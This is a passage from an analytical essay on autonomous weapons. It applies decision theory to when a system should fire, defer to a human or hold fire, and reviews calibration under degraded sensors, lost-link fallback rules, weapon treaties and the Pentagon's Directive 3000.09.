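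The records also understate the harm from holding fire. When a crew wrongly stops its weapon from firing at a real missile, investigators may record an enemy success instead of a failure of supervision. Armed forces that correct for their latest accident can also easily cause the opposite one. After the attack on the Stark, a better-known case of holding fire, the Navy stressed that captains could shoot first, which made an accident like the one on the Vincennes more likely. Similarly, the standby rule that followed the Tornado accident led to the confusion behind the loss of the F/A-18.

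Most of these inquiries also came from the government or armed force that had fired. Early official accounts can be badly wrong. Crowe first told the public that Iran Air 655 was diving and outside its normal corridor, but Fogarty's report contradicted him on both points, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Sincere witnesses can also be mistaken. Several of the ship's crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. It was above 12,000 feet, and according to the tapes, without which investigators might have believed the crew, it reached 7,800 only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

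The US Senate committee's draft bill proposes a database of failures and near misses, which could fill part of this gap if it also recorded every engagement that supervisors stopped, rightly or wrongly.

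## How certain a system should be before it acts

An air defence system can fail by shooting down an airliner or by letting a missile through. If it has to be more certain before it fires, it will shoot down fewer airliners but let more missiles through. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a simple formula for this trade-off.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a radar track has probability p of being a threat and is otherwise harmless. Attacking something harmless causes a loss F, failing to stop a real threat causes a loss M, and correct decisions cause no loss.

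If the system fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it holds fire, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M. Firing is the better choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which happens when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a wrong attack is four times as bad as a missed threat, so F is 4 and M is 1. The system should then fire only when the probability that the target is a threat exceeds 0.8. At a probability of 0.7, the expected harm is 1.2 from firing and 0.7 from holding fire. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M. It is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.99 if a wrong attack is 99 times as bad.

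The threshold drops below one half when missing a threat is the worse mistake. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) uses a version of this formula to study how people and computers can share the work of classifying objects on a radar screen. In its experiment, the penalty was 8 for labelling a harmless object hostile and 12 for labelling a hostile object harmless, which gives a threshold of 0.4. With that threshold, a system treats some objects as hostile when they are probably harmless. This may be sensible if the system then raises an alarm, but it is much harder to defend if the system fires a missile.

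Two past attacks give a rough idea of how the harm from wrongly holding fire compares with the harm from wrongly firing on a warship's behalf: 37 sailors died on the Stark, and 290 people died on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. If those losses were typical and only deaths counted, a captain would need to be about 89% sure that a target was hostile before firing, because 290 ÷ (290 + 37) is about 0.89.

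The formula also assumes that firing always stops the threat. If a weapon often misses real threats, the threshold should be higher. Suppose an interceptor hits only half of incoming missiles but would hit nearly any airliner. Firing at a missile then prevents only half as much harm on average, so the threshold rises from 0.8 to 4 ÷ (4 + 0.5), or 0.89.

### Why rare threats defeat good sensors

A sensor that almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can still be wrong about roughly half of the tracks it flags as missiles. Suppose 10 missiles and 10,000 friendly aircraft pass within a radar's range. The radar system flags 99% of the missiles and mistakenly flags 0.1% of the aircraft. On average it flags 9.9 missiles and 10 aircraft, so a flagged track has about a 50% chance of being a missile. An officer who hears that the radar detects 99% of missiles may wrongly assume that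 a flagged track is 99% likely to be one.

The proportions can be worse in a real war. Patriot's 2003 campaign involved nine enemy missiles and 41,000 coalition sorties. At that ratio, fewer than one in five tracks flagged by this imaginary radar would be missiles.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The table shows the results when the system flags a track only if both sensors flag it, and each has the same error rates as before.

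| | Missiles flagged | Aircraft flagged | Chance that a flagged track is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Two sensors with unrelated errors | 9.8 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Two sensors that share one false alarm in ten | 9.8 | 1.01 | 91% |
| Two sensors that share every false alarm | 9.8 | 10 | 49% |

Even a small overlap in the errors of two sources removes much of the benefit of using both. Such overlaps are common. Two identification systems may rely on the same broken transponder, or two recognition programs may have learned from the same pictures. People can share errors too, as when all of Ramos's sources agreed before his platoon fired on the wrong location. The danger of shared errors is one reason the United States checks warnings of nuclear attack with both satellites and radars, which work on different physical principles.

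Requiring two sensors to agree also roughly doubles the share of missiles that the system fails to flag, from 1% to 2%. Grounding most friendly aircraft can achieve a similar gain in certainty without causing the system to miss more missiles. If only 100 friendly aircraft are flying, the single radar flags 99 missiles for every aircraft, so a flagged track is 99% likely to be a missile.

### When to ask a person

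So far the system could only fire or hold fire. Suppose it can also ask a person, at a cost of d, which covers the harm from the delay and the chance that the person gets the answer wrong. Asking is better than holding fire when d is less than p × M, and better than firing when d is less than (1 − p) × F. The system should therefore ask when p lies between d ÷ M and 1 − d ÷ F. With F at 4 and M at 1, the ranges are:

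| Cost of asking | Hold fire | Ask | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.875 | Above 0.875 |
| 0.8 | Below 0.8 | Never | Above 0.8 |

A system needs to be much more certain before it fires by itself when asking a human causes little loss. A track with a 91% chance of being a missile is above the basic threshold of 80%, but firing has an expected loss of 0.36, compared with 0.2 for asking. If the loss from asking rises to 0.8, asking is no longer worthwhile at any level of certainty.

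Much of the disagreement about human approval is about d, the loss from asking a person. When a fast missile leaves an officer 13 seconds to respond, the delay alone could do too much harm to justify asking. Delay does almost no harm if the target is a headquarters that will still be there tomorrow. But d also depends on how well the person checks, since a reviewer who approves everything adds only delay.

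The idea of a third option comes from research on pattern recognition. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out the best rule for a program that may decline to classify a doubtful item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which the penalty for declining is 0.2 and the program should choose a class only if its probability is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. For a weapon, accurate probabilities matter most near the thresholds.

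Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking a person, but people are better at some cases than others. Later researchers developed "learning to defer", in which a program learns from examples which cases to pass on. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with first training the classifier and the deferral rule together in 2016, and Madras and colleagues with including human experts' decisions in the calculation. A targeting program trained this way might pass on lorries near a village, which analysts judge well, but classify radar signals itself because analysts judge them badly.

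Asking a person also becomes less worthwhile as reviewers get busier, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this effect in its model. Kaza and colleagues measured the effect with volunteers who had two minutes to classify between 6 and 15 objects on a simulated radar screen. The volunteers followed written steps that, when applied correctly, identified 87% of hostile objects and mislabelled 4.6% of harmless ones. Each object took about 12 seconds, so they could finish about ten, and the computer labelled any others at random.

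The results roughly matched a simple model in which people apply the steps to ten objects and judge the rest as if by coin toss. With 15 objects, that model gives a detection rate of about 75% and a false alarm rate of about 20%. The computer alone, using simpler steps, had rates of 81% and 18%. So people were clearly better than the computer with ten objects but slightly worse with 15.

In a second experiment, the computer chose which of 30 objects to refer to a person. It ranked them by how much a referral would reduce the expected loss, given how many objects the person already had. This worked significantly better than referring seven at random. The 14 participants whose results counted were members of the public and faced no real danger, so the exact numbers would not apply to a ship's crew. Still, the experiment shows why a force should measure its operators' error rates at different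 workloads before it sets a threshold for asking them.

The penalty for asking can also depend on what the object turns out to be. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) does this for robots that take instructions through a language model and can carry them out, ask a question or refuse. The penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction is 20, while the penalty for asking a question is 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should act only when it is at least about 95% sure that the instruction is clear.

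In air defence, delay does most of its harm when the threat is real. Suppose the harm from asking is 0.4 if the track is a missile and 0.05 if it is an airliner. With F at 4 and M at 1, the system should ask when the probability of a missile is between about 0.08 and 0.91. It would consult a person about many tracks that are probably harmless, and would need slightly less certainty to fire without asking.

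Derner tested the method on written instructions rather than working robots, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. He also cites studies in which telling language models the penalties for mistakes had little effect, or too small an effect, on how often they declined to answer. An army that uses such a model should therefore apply the threshold in separate software instead of telling the model the penalties and relying on it to adjust.

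### When stated confidence is wrong

All these rules depend on trustworthy probabilities. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated program gives each of 100 tracks a 90% chance of being a missile, about 90 of them are missiles. Overconfidence can make a dangerous decision look safe. Suppose asking a human carries a loss of 0.2 and firing wrongly carries a loss of 4. If the system reports 97% when the true figure is 70%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.12 from firing, so it fires without asking. The true expected loss is 1.2, six times the loss from asking.

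A system's confidence can be wrong because threats are rarer in the field than in its training data. If engineers train the imaginary radar's computer on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, 99.9% of the tracks it flags in that data are missiles. Where there are 1,000 aircraft for every missile, only 50% are, but the computer may still report 99.9% confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes this bias towards the training proportions, as well as methods for estimating the proportions in the field. Those methods assume that only the proportions have changed, so they don't work if the missiles look different from those in the training data.

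Bad weather and poor images cause a harder problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image-recognition models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur added at five levels. On the original pictures, the models were right 84% of the time on average, and their confidence was close to their accuracy.

| Added to the picture | Accuracy at the third level | Accuracy at the fifth level |
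|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

As the pictures got worse, accuracy fell and almost every model became more overconfident. Referring low-confidence cases to a person would make the loss of accuracy manageable if confidence fell too, but it does not catch mistakes made with high confidence. On clear pictures, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. Under the heaviest cloud, this benefit almost vanished.

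Temperature scaling, the usual repair, adjusts all of a model's confidence scores by a single factor, which engineers choose using test pictures. Lehmann and colleagues chose the factor using clear pictures, as an army might before a war, and it left the errors under cloud essentially unchanged. A different statistical method roughly halved the error in severe cloud but tripled it in clear conditions. Buyers could not use clear pictures to choose a model either, because the ranking of models by calibration in good conditions had almost no relation to their ranking under heavier cloud.

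These models classified scenes such as types of land, and the clouds were artificial, so the figures do not carry over to a tank-hunting drone. But earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), found a similar pattern, with calibration getting worse in new conditions even where accuracy partly held up. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that adjustments made after training helped under mild changes in conditions but could worsen calibration under severe ones. For radar images, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists measuring uncertainty and recognising unfamiliar targets as tasks for future research.

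An enemy can also deliberately cause a system to make confident mistakes. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows that deliberately altering a picture can make a program more confident in a wrong answer than it was in the right answer for the original. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), a program that detects AI-generated images mistook 1% of them for real ones under normal conditions and 35.6% when someone had altered them to deceive it, and it was overconfident about its mistakes.

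Deception can also lower a system's confidence. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that a program that detects objects in radar images raised false alarms, missed objects and had unusually low confidence. An enemy could overload the people supervising a system by making hundreds of harmless objects look doubtful, because the system would ask a person whenever its confidence was low.

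Lehmann and colleagues suggest using signals other than the model's own confidence, such as how far its internal representation of an image is from those it produced in training. They have not shown that this would work reliably. In the meantime, an army can restrict independent action to conditions in which it has tested the system. If a munition has performed well only in clear weather and light snow, it should not select targets in fog without human authorisation, however high its confidence score.

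Such tests have to be large. To be 95% sure that a system mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, testers need about 3,000 friendly tracks without a single error. For a rate below one in 100,000, they need about 300,000. The tracks also have to resemble what the system will face in use, and an enemy has an incentive to behave in ways the tests didn't cover.

### Identification, intent and weapon control orders

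Armed forces usually express their thresholds in words instead of probabilities. The rules card that American ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003 required positive identification before an attack. It defined this as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one, but gave no figure. Soldiers without positive identification were to contact the next higher commander, which is Chow's third option.

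Knowing what an object is may not be enough to justify firing on it. Under the standing American rules for self-defence, forces can respond to a hostile act, which is an attack, or to hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent one. In 1988 the United States was not formally at war with Iran, so an Iranian fighter was not a target just because it was a fighter. Suppose a captain is 95% sure that an aircraft is an F-14, and one in five F-14s that approach in this way is about to attack. The probability that the aircraft is an F-14 about to attack is 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. Recognition software can provide the 95% figure, but the one-in-five figure depends on politics, recent events and what the pilot is thinking.

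Air defence units also receive weapon control orders, which tell them how to treat aircraft they have not identified:

- Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

A system may therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under "free", but under "tight" only if the aircraft appears to be attacking. The cost-ratio rule shows when each order makes sense. With a threshold of 0.8, firing at unidentified aircraft is justified if 90 of every 100 are hostile, but not if only 20 are. A commander might therefore choose "free" over an area closed to friendly aircraft and "tight" near an airport, even with the same sensors.

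An automatic system could follow the same orders, but the exception for self-defence is a weak point. The Patriot crew that hit the British Tornado fired under that exception. When the same computer identifies the target and determines whether the battery is under attack, one error can trigger the exception and bypass the stricter order.

### Casualty estimates that send a decision up the ranks

A rule can also use expected harm as its threshold. Before a planned strike, staff estimate how many civilians it will kill, based on the weapon, the building and the number of people likely to be inside. If the estimate exceeds a set figure, a more senior person has to approve the strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any air strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that commanders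 had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had been approved.

The approvals may have been more than a formality, since commanders may have dropped the weakest proposals before they reached Rumsfeld. But that record does show that a rule about who decides doesn't itself set a limit on harm.

A threshold for each strike also misses harm that builds up across many strikes. Ten strikes with an expected toll of 29 each could kill 290 civilians without any of them being referred to the defense secretary. Autonomous weapons make this problem more serious because a force can launch them in large numbers. The tank-hunting munition in the earlier example had an expected 0.03 wrong attacks per one-hour mission. No commander would refer a mission upwards for that, but 1,000 missions would hit about 30 lorries. A second limit, on the total expected harm in a week or a campaign, would require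 a higher-ranking officer to decide before that happened.

The average expected death toll can also be low when there is a small chance of many deaths. A strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing 200 people has an expected toll of 20, which is below the 2003 figure. A force that wants senior officers to consider such a strike needs a threshold for the worst plausible outcome as well as one for the average.

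### The directive's definition of failure

Directive 3000.09 accepts that some risk is unavoidable. The Department of Defense defines a failure as any loss of intended function, including one caused by human error, jamming, decoys or unexpected situations. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

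In terms of the cost-ratio rule, the directive rules out setting M at zero. If missing a threat did no harm, the threshold would be F ÷ F, or 1, and the system would fire only if it was completely certain. The directive also accounts for differences in F by requiring testing to a standard that matches the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A gun that might hit an airliner should undergo more demanding tests than a jammer that might interrupt a radio.

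But the directive doesn't define "acceptable", and it gives no figures for the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability it calls for. Figures for particular weapons may well be classified, because an enemy who knew them could design decoys to exploit them. The Pentagon could still publish the method, including which harms it counts and who decides how much weight each one gets.

### The objection that no number can weigh lives

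Many people find it repugnant to put a weight on a life, and some think it is also a mistake. Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge", and argues that more data and computing power will not change this. On this view, a formula for p, F and M leaves out what a good officer does, such as noticing that a situation is unlike any in the training manual.

The numbers can also look more precise than they are. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates an officer and an AI program that together weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The starting scores are 0.50 for the officer and 0.40 for the program. A real headquarters has no obvious way to measure such things to two decimal places, and no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage.

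Defenders of thresholds reply that any rule for when to fire implies how bad a wrong attack is relative to a missed threat, even if nobody writes the ratio down. A rule to fire above 90% certainty implies that a wrong attack is nine times as bad, because 0.9 ÷ 0.1 is 9. A 50% threshold implies that the two are equally bad. A rule never to fire without complete certainty gives no weight to the people an incoming missile might kill.

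This reply is convincing for machines, which apply the same rule every time, but less so for people, because an officer who judges each case separately may have no stable ratio and may not want one. Someone who thinks only a person should decide to kill can accept the arithmetic and still refuse to let a machine act on it.

Some considerations should stay out of the ratio. The law forbids attacking a soldier who has surrendered, however useful the attack would be, so a system should treat that as a fixed limit instead of weighing it against the attack's benefits. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war that the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Britain takes this to mean substantial doubt, which sets a threshold in words. The calculation of about 89% for a warship also gave equal weight to the lives of sailors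 and airline passengers, although many people think that armed forces should accept more risk to themselves to protect civilians. Giving civilian lives more weight would raise F relative to M, and so raise the threshold.

The exact weights often matter less than the quality of the evidence. If reasonable people put the ratio anywhere between 2 and 19, the threshold lies between 0.67 and 0.95. Anywhere in that range, a track flagged by one radar at 50% fails and one confirmed by two independent sensors at 99.9% passes. The weights matter only for cases in between, such as the track at 91%. Armed forces could find out how far their officers disagree by showing them realistic cases with different levels of certainty and recording when each would fire. If some would fire at 70% and others would wait for 95%, a senior commander should choose between them before the weapon is programmed, because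 otherwise whoever programs it will make that choice.

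## What a system should do when contact is lost or it cannot decide

A system that requests a decision from a person may get no answer. The enemy may have jammed the link, the operator may be dead or busy, or the system's camera may have failed. A weapon's fallback behaviour is what it does in these circumstances, and its designers have to choose it long before launch.

### Which error is worse

Engineers call equipment fail-safe if it goes into a harmless state when something breaks. A train's brakes, for example, clamp on when they lose air pressure. Fail-operational equipment keeps working despite the fault. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because they can't stop harmlessly in mid-air.

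An attacking weapon can usually default to a harmless action. A loitering munition that loses contact with its operator can circle and wait, break off the attack, fly home, or disarm itself and land in an empty field. The target survives, but the army can often attack it again. Holding fire is not a safe default for a ship under missile attack, because the missile keeps coming. The Phalanx gun on the USS Stark was on standby when Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987.

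Under the cost-ratio rule, if a wrong attack is four times as bad as a missed target, a weapon should attack only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If the army could find and attack the same target later in three cases out of four, missing it now is only a quarter as bad, and the threshold rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 0.25), or 94%. A munition should therefore normally hold fire when no answer arrives from the operator, but a ship's gun can fire without one, provided that the crew has already switched it to automatic and the track behaves like a missile.

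That exception should not cover every defensive weapon. If the gun on a drone boat loses contact with its supervisor near a fishing fleet, shooting endangers the fishermen, while holding fire risks only the boat, which has no one aboard. Automatic nuclear retaliation, which would treat lost contact as a reason to strike, raises much more serious problems.

Building the fallback into the weapon is safer than relying on a person's restraint, as the loss of flight 752 showed.

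### Treaties that make weapons switch themselves off

Governments agreed on fallback rules for weapons more than a century ago. The convention on sea mines that they signed at The Hague in 1907 made three demands:

- A drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
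- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

A modern munition could follow close equivalents of all three by disarming when it has been out of contact for a set time, when it leaves its permitted area, or when its attack has failed.

The convention had large gaps. Countries that did not yet have such mines only had to convert their old ones "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. According to the legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war since and does not strictly cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship without touching it. But it has influenced the customary law on sea mines, which also binds states that never signed the convention.

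For land mines, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) added limits on failure rates. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that disables it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10% failed to self-destruct in that time, the back-up would have to disable 99 of every 100 of them.

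The back-up has to work differently from the self-destruct mechanism, which must function at the right moment. Self-deactivation relies instead on something running out, such as the fuse's battery. A munition can use the same principle if its warhead cannot detonate without power. It would still contain explosives, so a child who picked it up might not be safe.

The protocol also allows an army to lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either mechanism if it fences and marks the area, has soldiers monitor it, and clears the mines before leaving. If the enemy drives those soldiers out, the army is excused from these duties for as long as it cannot carry them out, but the mines stay live. Jamming creates the same problem for a weapon whose only safeguard is a supervisor, because it can cut off the supervisor and leave the weapon active.

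The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) treats a weapon's ability to find a target as a safety feature. It bans munitions that scatter small explosive charges unless they meet five conditions. Each munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than 4 kg, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. The stated purpose of these conditions is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. The usual example of an exempt weapon is the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles.

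This exemption addresses the case of a weapon that cannot decide. A submunition that finds no target must not wait for one to appear. Unlike the 1996 protocol, the convention sets no maximum failure rate for the electronics, so a state can formally comply while using a mechanism that often fails.

All these rules mainly address weapons that stay dangerous after they are no longer needed. A mine that kills a farmer on its third day has not exceeded the protocol's failure limits, because it was supposed to be active. The Geneva draft on autonomous weapons also calls for self-destruction or a way to deactivate the weapon, but a munition that searches for an hour can do most of its harm before any such deadline, so rules are also needed for what it may attack before then.

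### The Pentagon's 2012 and 2023 rules

The first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could therefore finish an attack on a tank that its operator had picked, but could not pick and attack another tank by itself.

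The Department of Defense left this clause out of the 2023 version. It kept and strengthened a more general rule about weapons that cannot complete an attack as intended.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| New targets after losing contact | Forbidden for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No specific rule |
| Limits that trigger the general rule | The time that commanders and operators intend | Time, area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
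| What the weapon must do if it cannot keep to them | End the engagement, or "seek" more operator input before continuing | End the engagement, or "obtain" more operator input before continuing |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when a link fails. A drone that sends a request and gets no reply has not obtained input, although a designer could have argued that it had "sought" it.

The missing clause makes less difference than it first appears. It was never an absolute ban, since senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside it. Under the 2023 text, a drone meant to pick new targets when it loses contact generally needs senior review, because it has an autonomous mode and so does not count as purely semi-autonomous. However, the 2023 text no longer gives a plain instruction that an engineer could design to and a tester could check.

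Neither version of the directive requires an autonomous weapon to stop just because it loses contact. Suppose officials have approved a munition that hunts tanks by itself, and a commander gives it an hour to search a valley. If its link fails after ten minutes, it is still within its time and area limits, so the 2023 rule lets it continue for the other 50 minutes. The commander could prevent this by making a working link one of the mission's constraints, but the directive does not require that.

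The rules are stricter for weapons that are exempt from senior review because an operator supervises them. The operator must be able to stop an engagement even if the weapon system fails, and jamming counts as a cause of failure under the directive. So a drone boat's gun that keeps firing when an enemy jams its only link probably would not qualify as operator-supervised. It would need to have a second link or hold fire when the first one fails.

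### What military drones do when the link drops

Large military drones have long had lost-link procedures. Before take-off, the crew typically loads a route for the aircraft to follow if it receives no signal for a set time, and updates it during the flight. The drone may climb to regain a line of sight to an antenna, then fly to a holding point and circle while it tries to reconnect. If that fails, it flies back towards base, where it can land itself or another crew can take over by direct radio. A person has to order each missile launch from a remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper, so the drone cannot launch missiles while the link is down.

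These procedures can fail. In September 2009 an armed Reaper stopped responding to its crew over Afghanistan and headed for the border with Tajikistan, and an American fighter brought it down. The following August, the US Navy lost contact with an unarmed Fire Scout helicopter drone in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back as it should have, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

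Small attack drones have fewer options. Many cannot land safely with a live warhead, and one that flies straight home may lead the enemy to its operator. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well, so the drone may be unable to find its way home.

A weapon also has more difficulty keeping to its limits when it loses track of its position. Suppose a munition without satellite signals estimates its position from its speed and heading, and its error grows by 2% of the distance it flies. After 20 km, it could be 400 m from its estimated position. To avoid leaving its permitted area, it would have to keep that estimated position at least 400 m inside the edge. If the area is too small for that margin, the munition should probably end the attack under the 2023 rule.

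### Onboard guidance under jamming

Ukrainian forces are making more use of drones that can complete a mission instead of turning back when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators, according to an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment cited in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The regiment works with such drones, so his account is good evidence that they are in use, but not of how often they hit the targets their pilots chose.

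The machine's share of the work varies. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes drones that people still fly manually to the target, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. He thinks full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) describes a broader role for AI, which also helps drones and missiles navigate and correct their routes under jamming.

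In a simple version of onboard guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video screen. The software stores that part of the image, finds the closest match in each new frame, and steers to keep the match in the centre. Many links between pilot and drone fail near the target, where the drone flies low and the defender's jammers are close. If the link fails 500 m from the target, a drone flying at 25 m/s covers the remaining distance in 20 seconds, so the pilot may have seen the target less than half a minute before impact.

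Just Security notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target by themselves after losing their data link. Operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

A drone that picks a new target after losing contact differs from one that only finishes its pilot's attack. Russia's V2U reportedly picks new targets, and by some accounts the Kargu-2 drones in Libya did too. Makers could truthfully describe either kind of drone as "resistant to jamming", so buyers and regulators need to ask what the drone may attack after the link fails.

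### When finishing becomes choosing

Finishing an attack is clearly different from choosing a new target while the chosen vehicle stays in view, but the distinction is less clear when the vehicle disappears behind a barn and the software detects a similar one on the other side.

A designer can use the target's speed to limit where a munition may look for a target it has lost. A tank that moves at 10 m/s and is out of sight for five seconds can be at most 50 m from where it vanished. If the software finds one matching tank inside that circle, it is probably the same one. If it finds two, or the only match is 200 m away, attacking means choosing a target that nobody selected. The munition should break off the attack, even if both vehicles are enemy tanks, because the operator may have picked the original one for a reason that isn't in the software's data, such as its distance from a house.

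A selection also becomes less reliable with time. Suppose an operator is 95% sure that a tank is a lawful target, and the chance that it still is one falls by 2% each minute. With a threshold of 80%, the selection should expire after about eight minutes. For a bus that has been carrying soldiers, the chance might fall by 10% a minute, and the selection would last about a minute and a half. These rates are invented, but an army could estimate real ones from drone footage by recording how often vehicles change their use or surroundings. The directive sets no time limit on a selection, but one would be fairly easy to add with these estimates.

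### A loitering munition that loses its link

Suppose an army sends a munition to look for tanks in a valley, and an operator must approve each target. If the munition loses contact with the operator, the most cautious reasonable action depends on when this happens.

| When contact is lost | What the munition has | Conservative action |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | A search area and a target type | Stop looking for targets, go to a holding point and try to reconnect; then return, or disarm and come down in a place chosen beforehand |
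| During selection | A possible target that the operator is looking at | Treat silence as "no"; keep the target in view while trying to reconnect, then give up after a set time |
| After selection, before the dive | An approved target | Attack only while the munition has tracked the target without a break and the approval has not expired; otherwise abort |
| During the dive | An approved target a few seconds away | Continue if the target is still in view; otherwise steer for open ground and disarm |

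Losing contact is most awkward in the middle of target selection. If jamming starts just as the operator presses "approve", no confirmation comes back, and the operator cannot tell whether the message arrived. Sending more confirmations does not solve this, because the last one can always get lost. A better solution is to give each approval an expiry time. The munition may attack before that time only if it has received the whole message with a valid code. Until the approval expires, the operator has to assume that an attack is coming and keep friendly troops away from the tank.

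An army could reasonably apply stricter rules after target selection if the target is a person, who may surrender seconds after the operator receives the last image. Aborting whenever the link fails would protect someone who surrenders, but it would also stop many attacks on people who were still fighting.

Aborting an attack can also be dangerous. A munition that self-destructs over a village may kill the people the abort was meant to protect, and one that lands intact may injure whoever finds it or give the enemy a warhead to reuse. Planners should therefore choose where the munition comes down as carefully as they choose the target area, and make sure it keeps enough battery power to get there.

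### Does a predictable abort invite jamming?

Critics of cautious defaults object that if munitions turn back whenever they lose contact, an enemy with enough jammers can stop nearly all of them. Near the front in Ukraine, where jamming is common, a strict rule could stop so many attacks that soldiers would look for ways to switch it off.

A rule that munitions must abort when they lose contact stops fewer attacks if it exempts those with a target the operator has already approved. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of 100 munitions, 30 before the operator has selected a target and 30 afterwards. If every jammed munition aborts, 40 attack. If those with an approved target may continue, 70 attack, still without a machine selecting any target.

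If the other 30 munitions chose their own targets instead of aborting, and 5% of their choices were wrong, they would make 28.5 correct attacks and 1.5 wrong ones on average. If a wrong attack is four times as bad as a missed target, the harm equals 6 missed targets, well below the gain of 28.5. But if munitions that abort can come back, and three-quarters of the missed targets are hit later, the gain is only about 7.1, slightly more than the harm. With the same chance of a later hit but 10% of choices wrong, the gain falls to about 6.8 and the harm rises to 12, so aborting is clearly better.

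An enemy can raise that error rate. If it knows that a jammed munition chooses its own target, it can jam the munition and put out decoys. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) explains why jamming may be losing its effect against AI guidance and discusses whether dummy targets can fool it. A decoy usually only wastes a munition, but an unscrupulous defender could put one beside a crowded building and let the attacker take the blame. An enemy can therefore exploit a predictable attack too, and the results can be worse than a wasted flight.

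Armies can also make the link harder to break. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The pilot keeps a live picture until impact, although the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or snap. Other drones can relay a radio signal from above, and a munition can back away from the jammer, reconnect and try again from another direction. A jammer also reveals its position when it transmits, which exposes it to weapons that home in on radio signals.

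None of this helps much against a target that appears for two minutes in a heavily jammed area and then disappears for good. The hardest example is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, because people may die if it escapes. A commander who expects such targets can ask in advance for approval to let the munition select them within a small area and a short time. The munition would then be an autonomous weapon from launch, and would undergo the testing and review this requires, rather than a supervised weapon that becomes autonomous when an enemy jams it.

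## Whether warning sensors and nuclear weapons need stricter rules

An unarmed sensor can help start a war, because armed forces react to what it reports and sometimes to what it does. Many sensor errors are easy to correct. If a camera labels a lorry as a tank, an analyst can look again. But some actions carry more risk, because another armed force may respond before anyone notices a mistake:

- Declaring an attack. A system that wrongly reports incoming missiles can lead commanders to launch aircraft or fire back.
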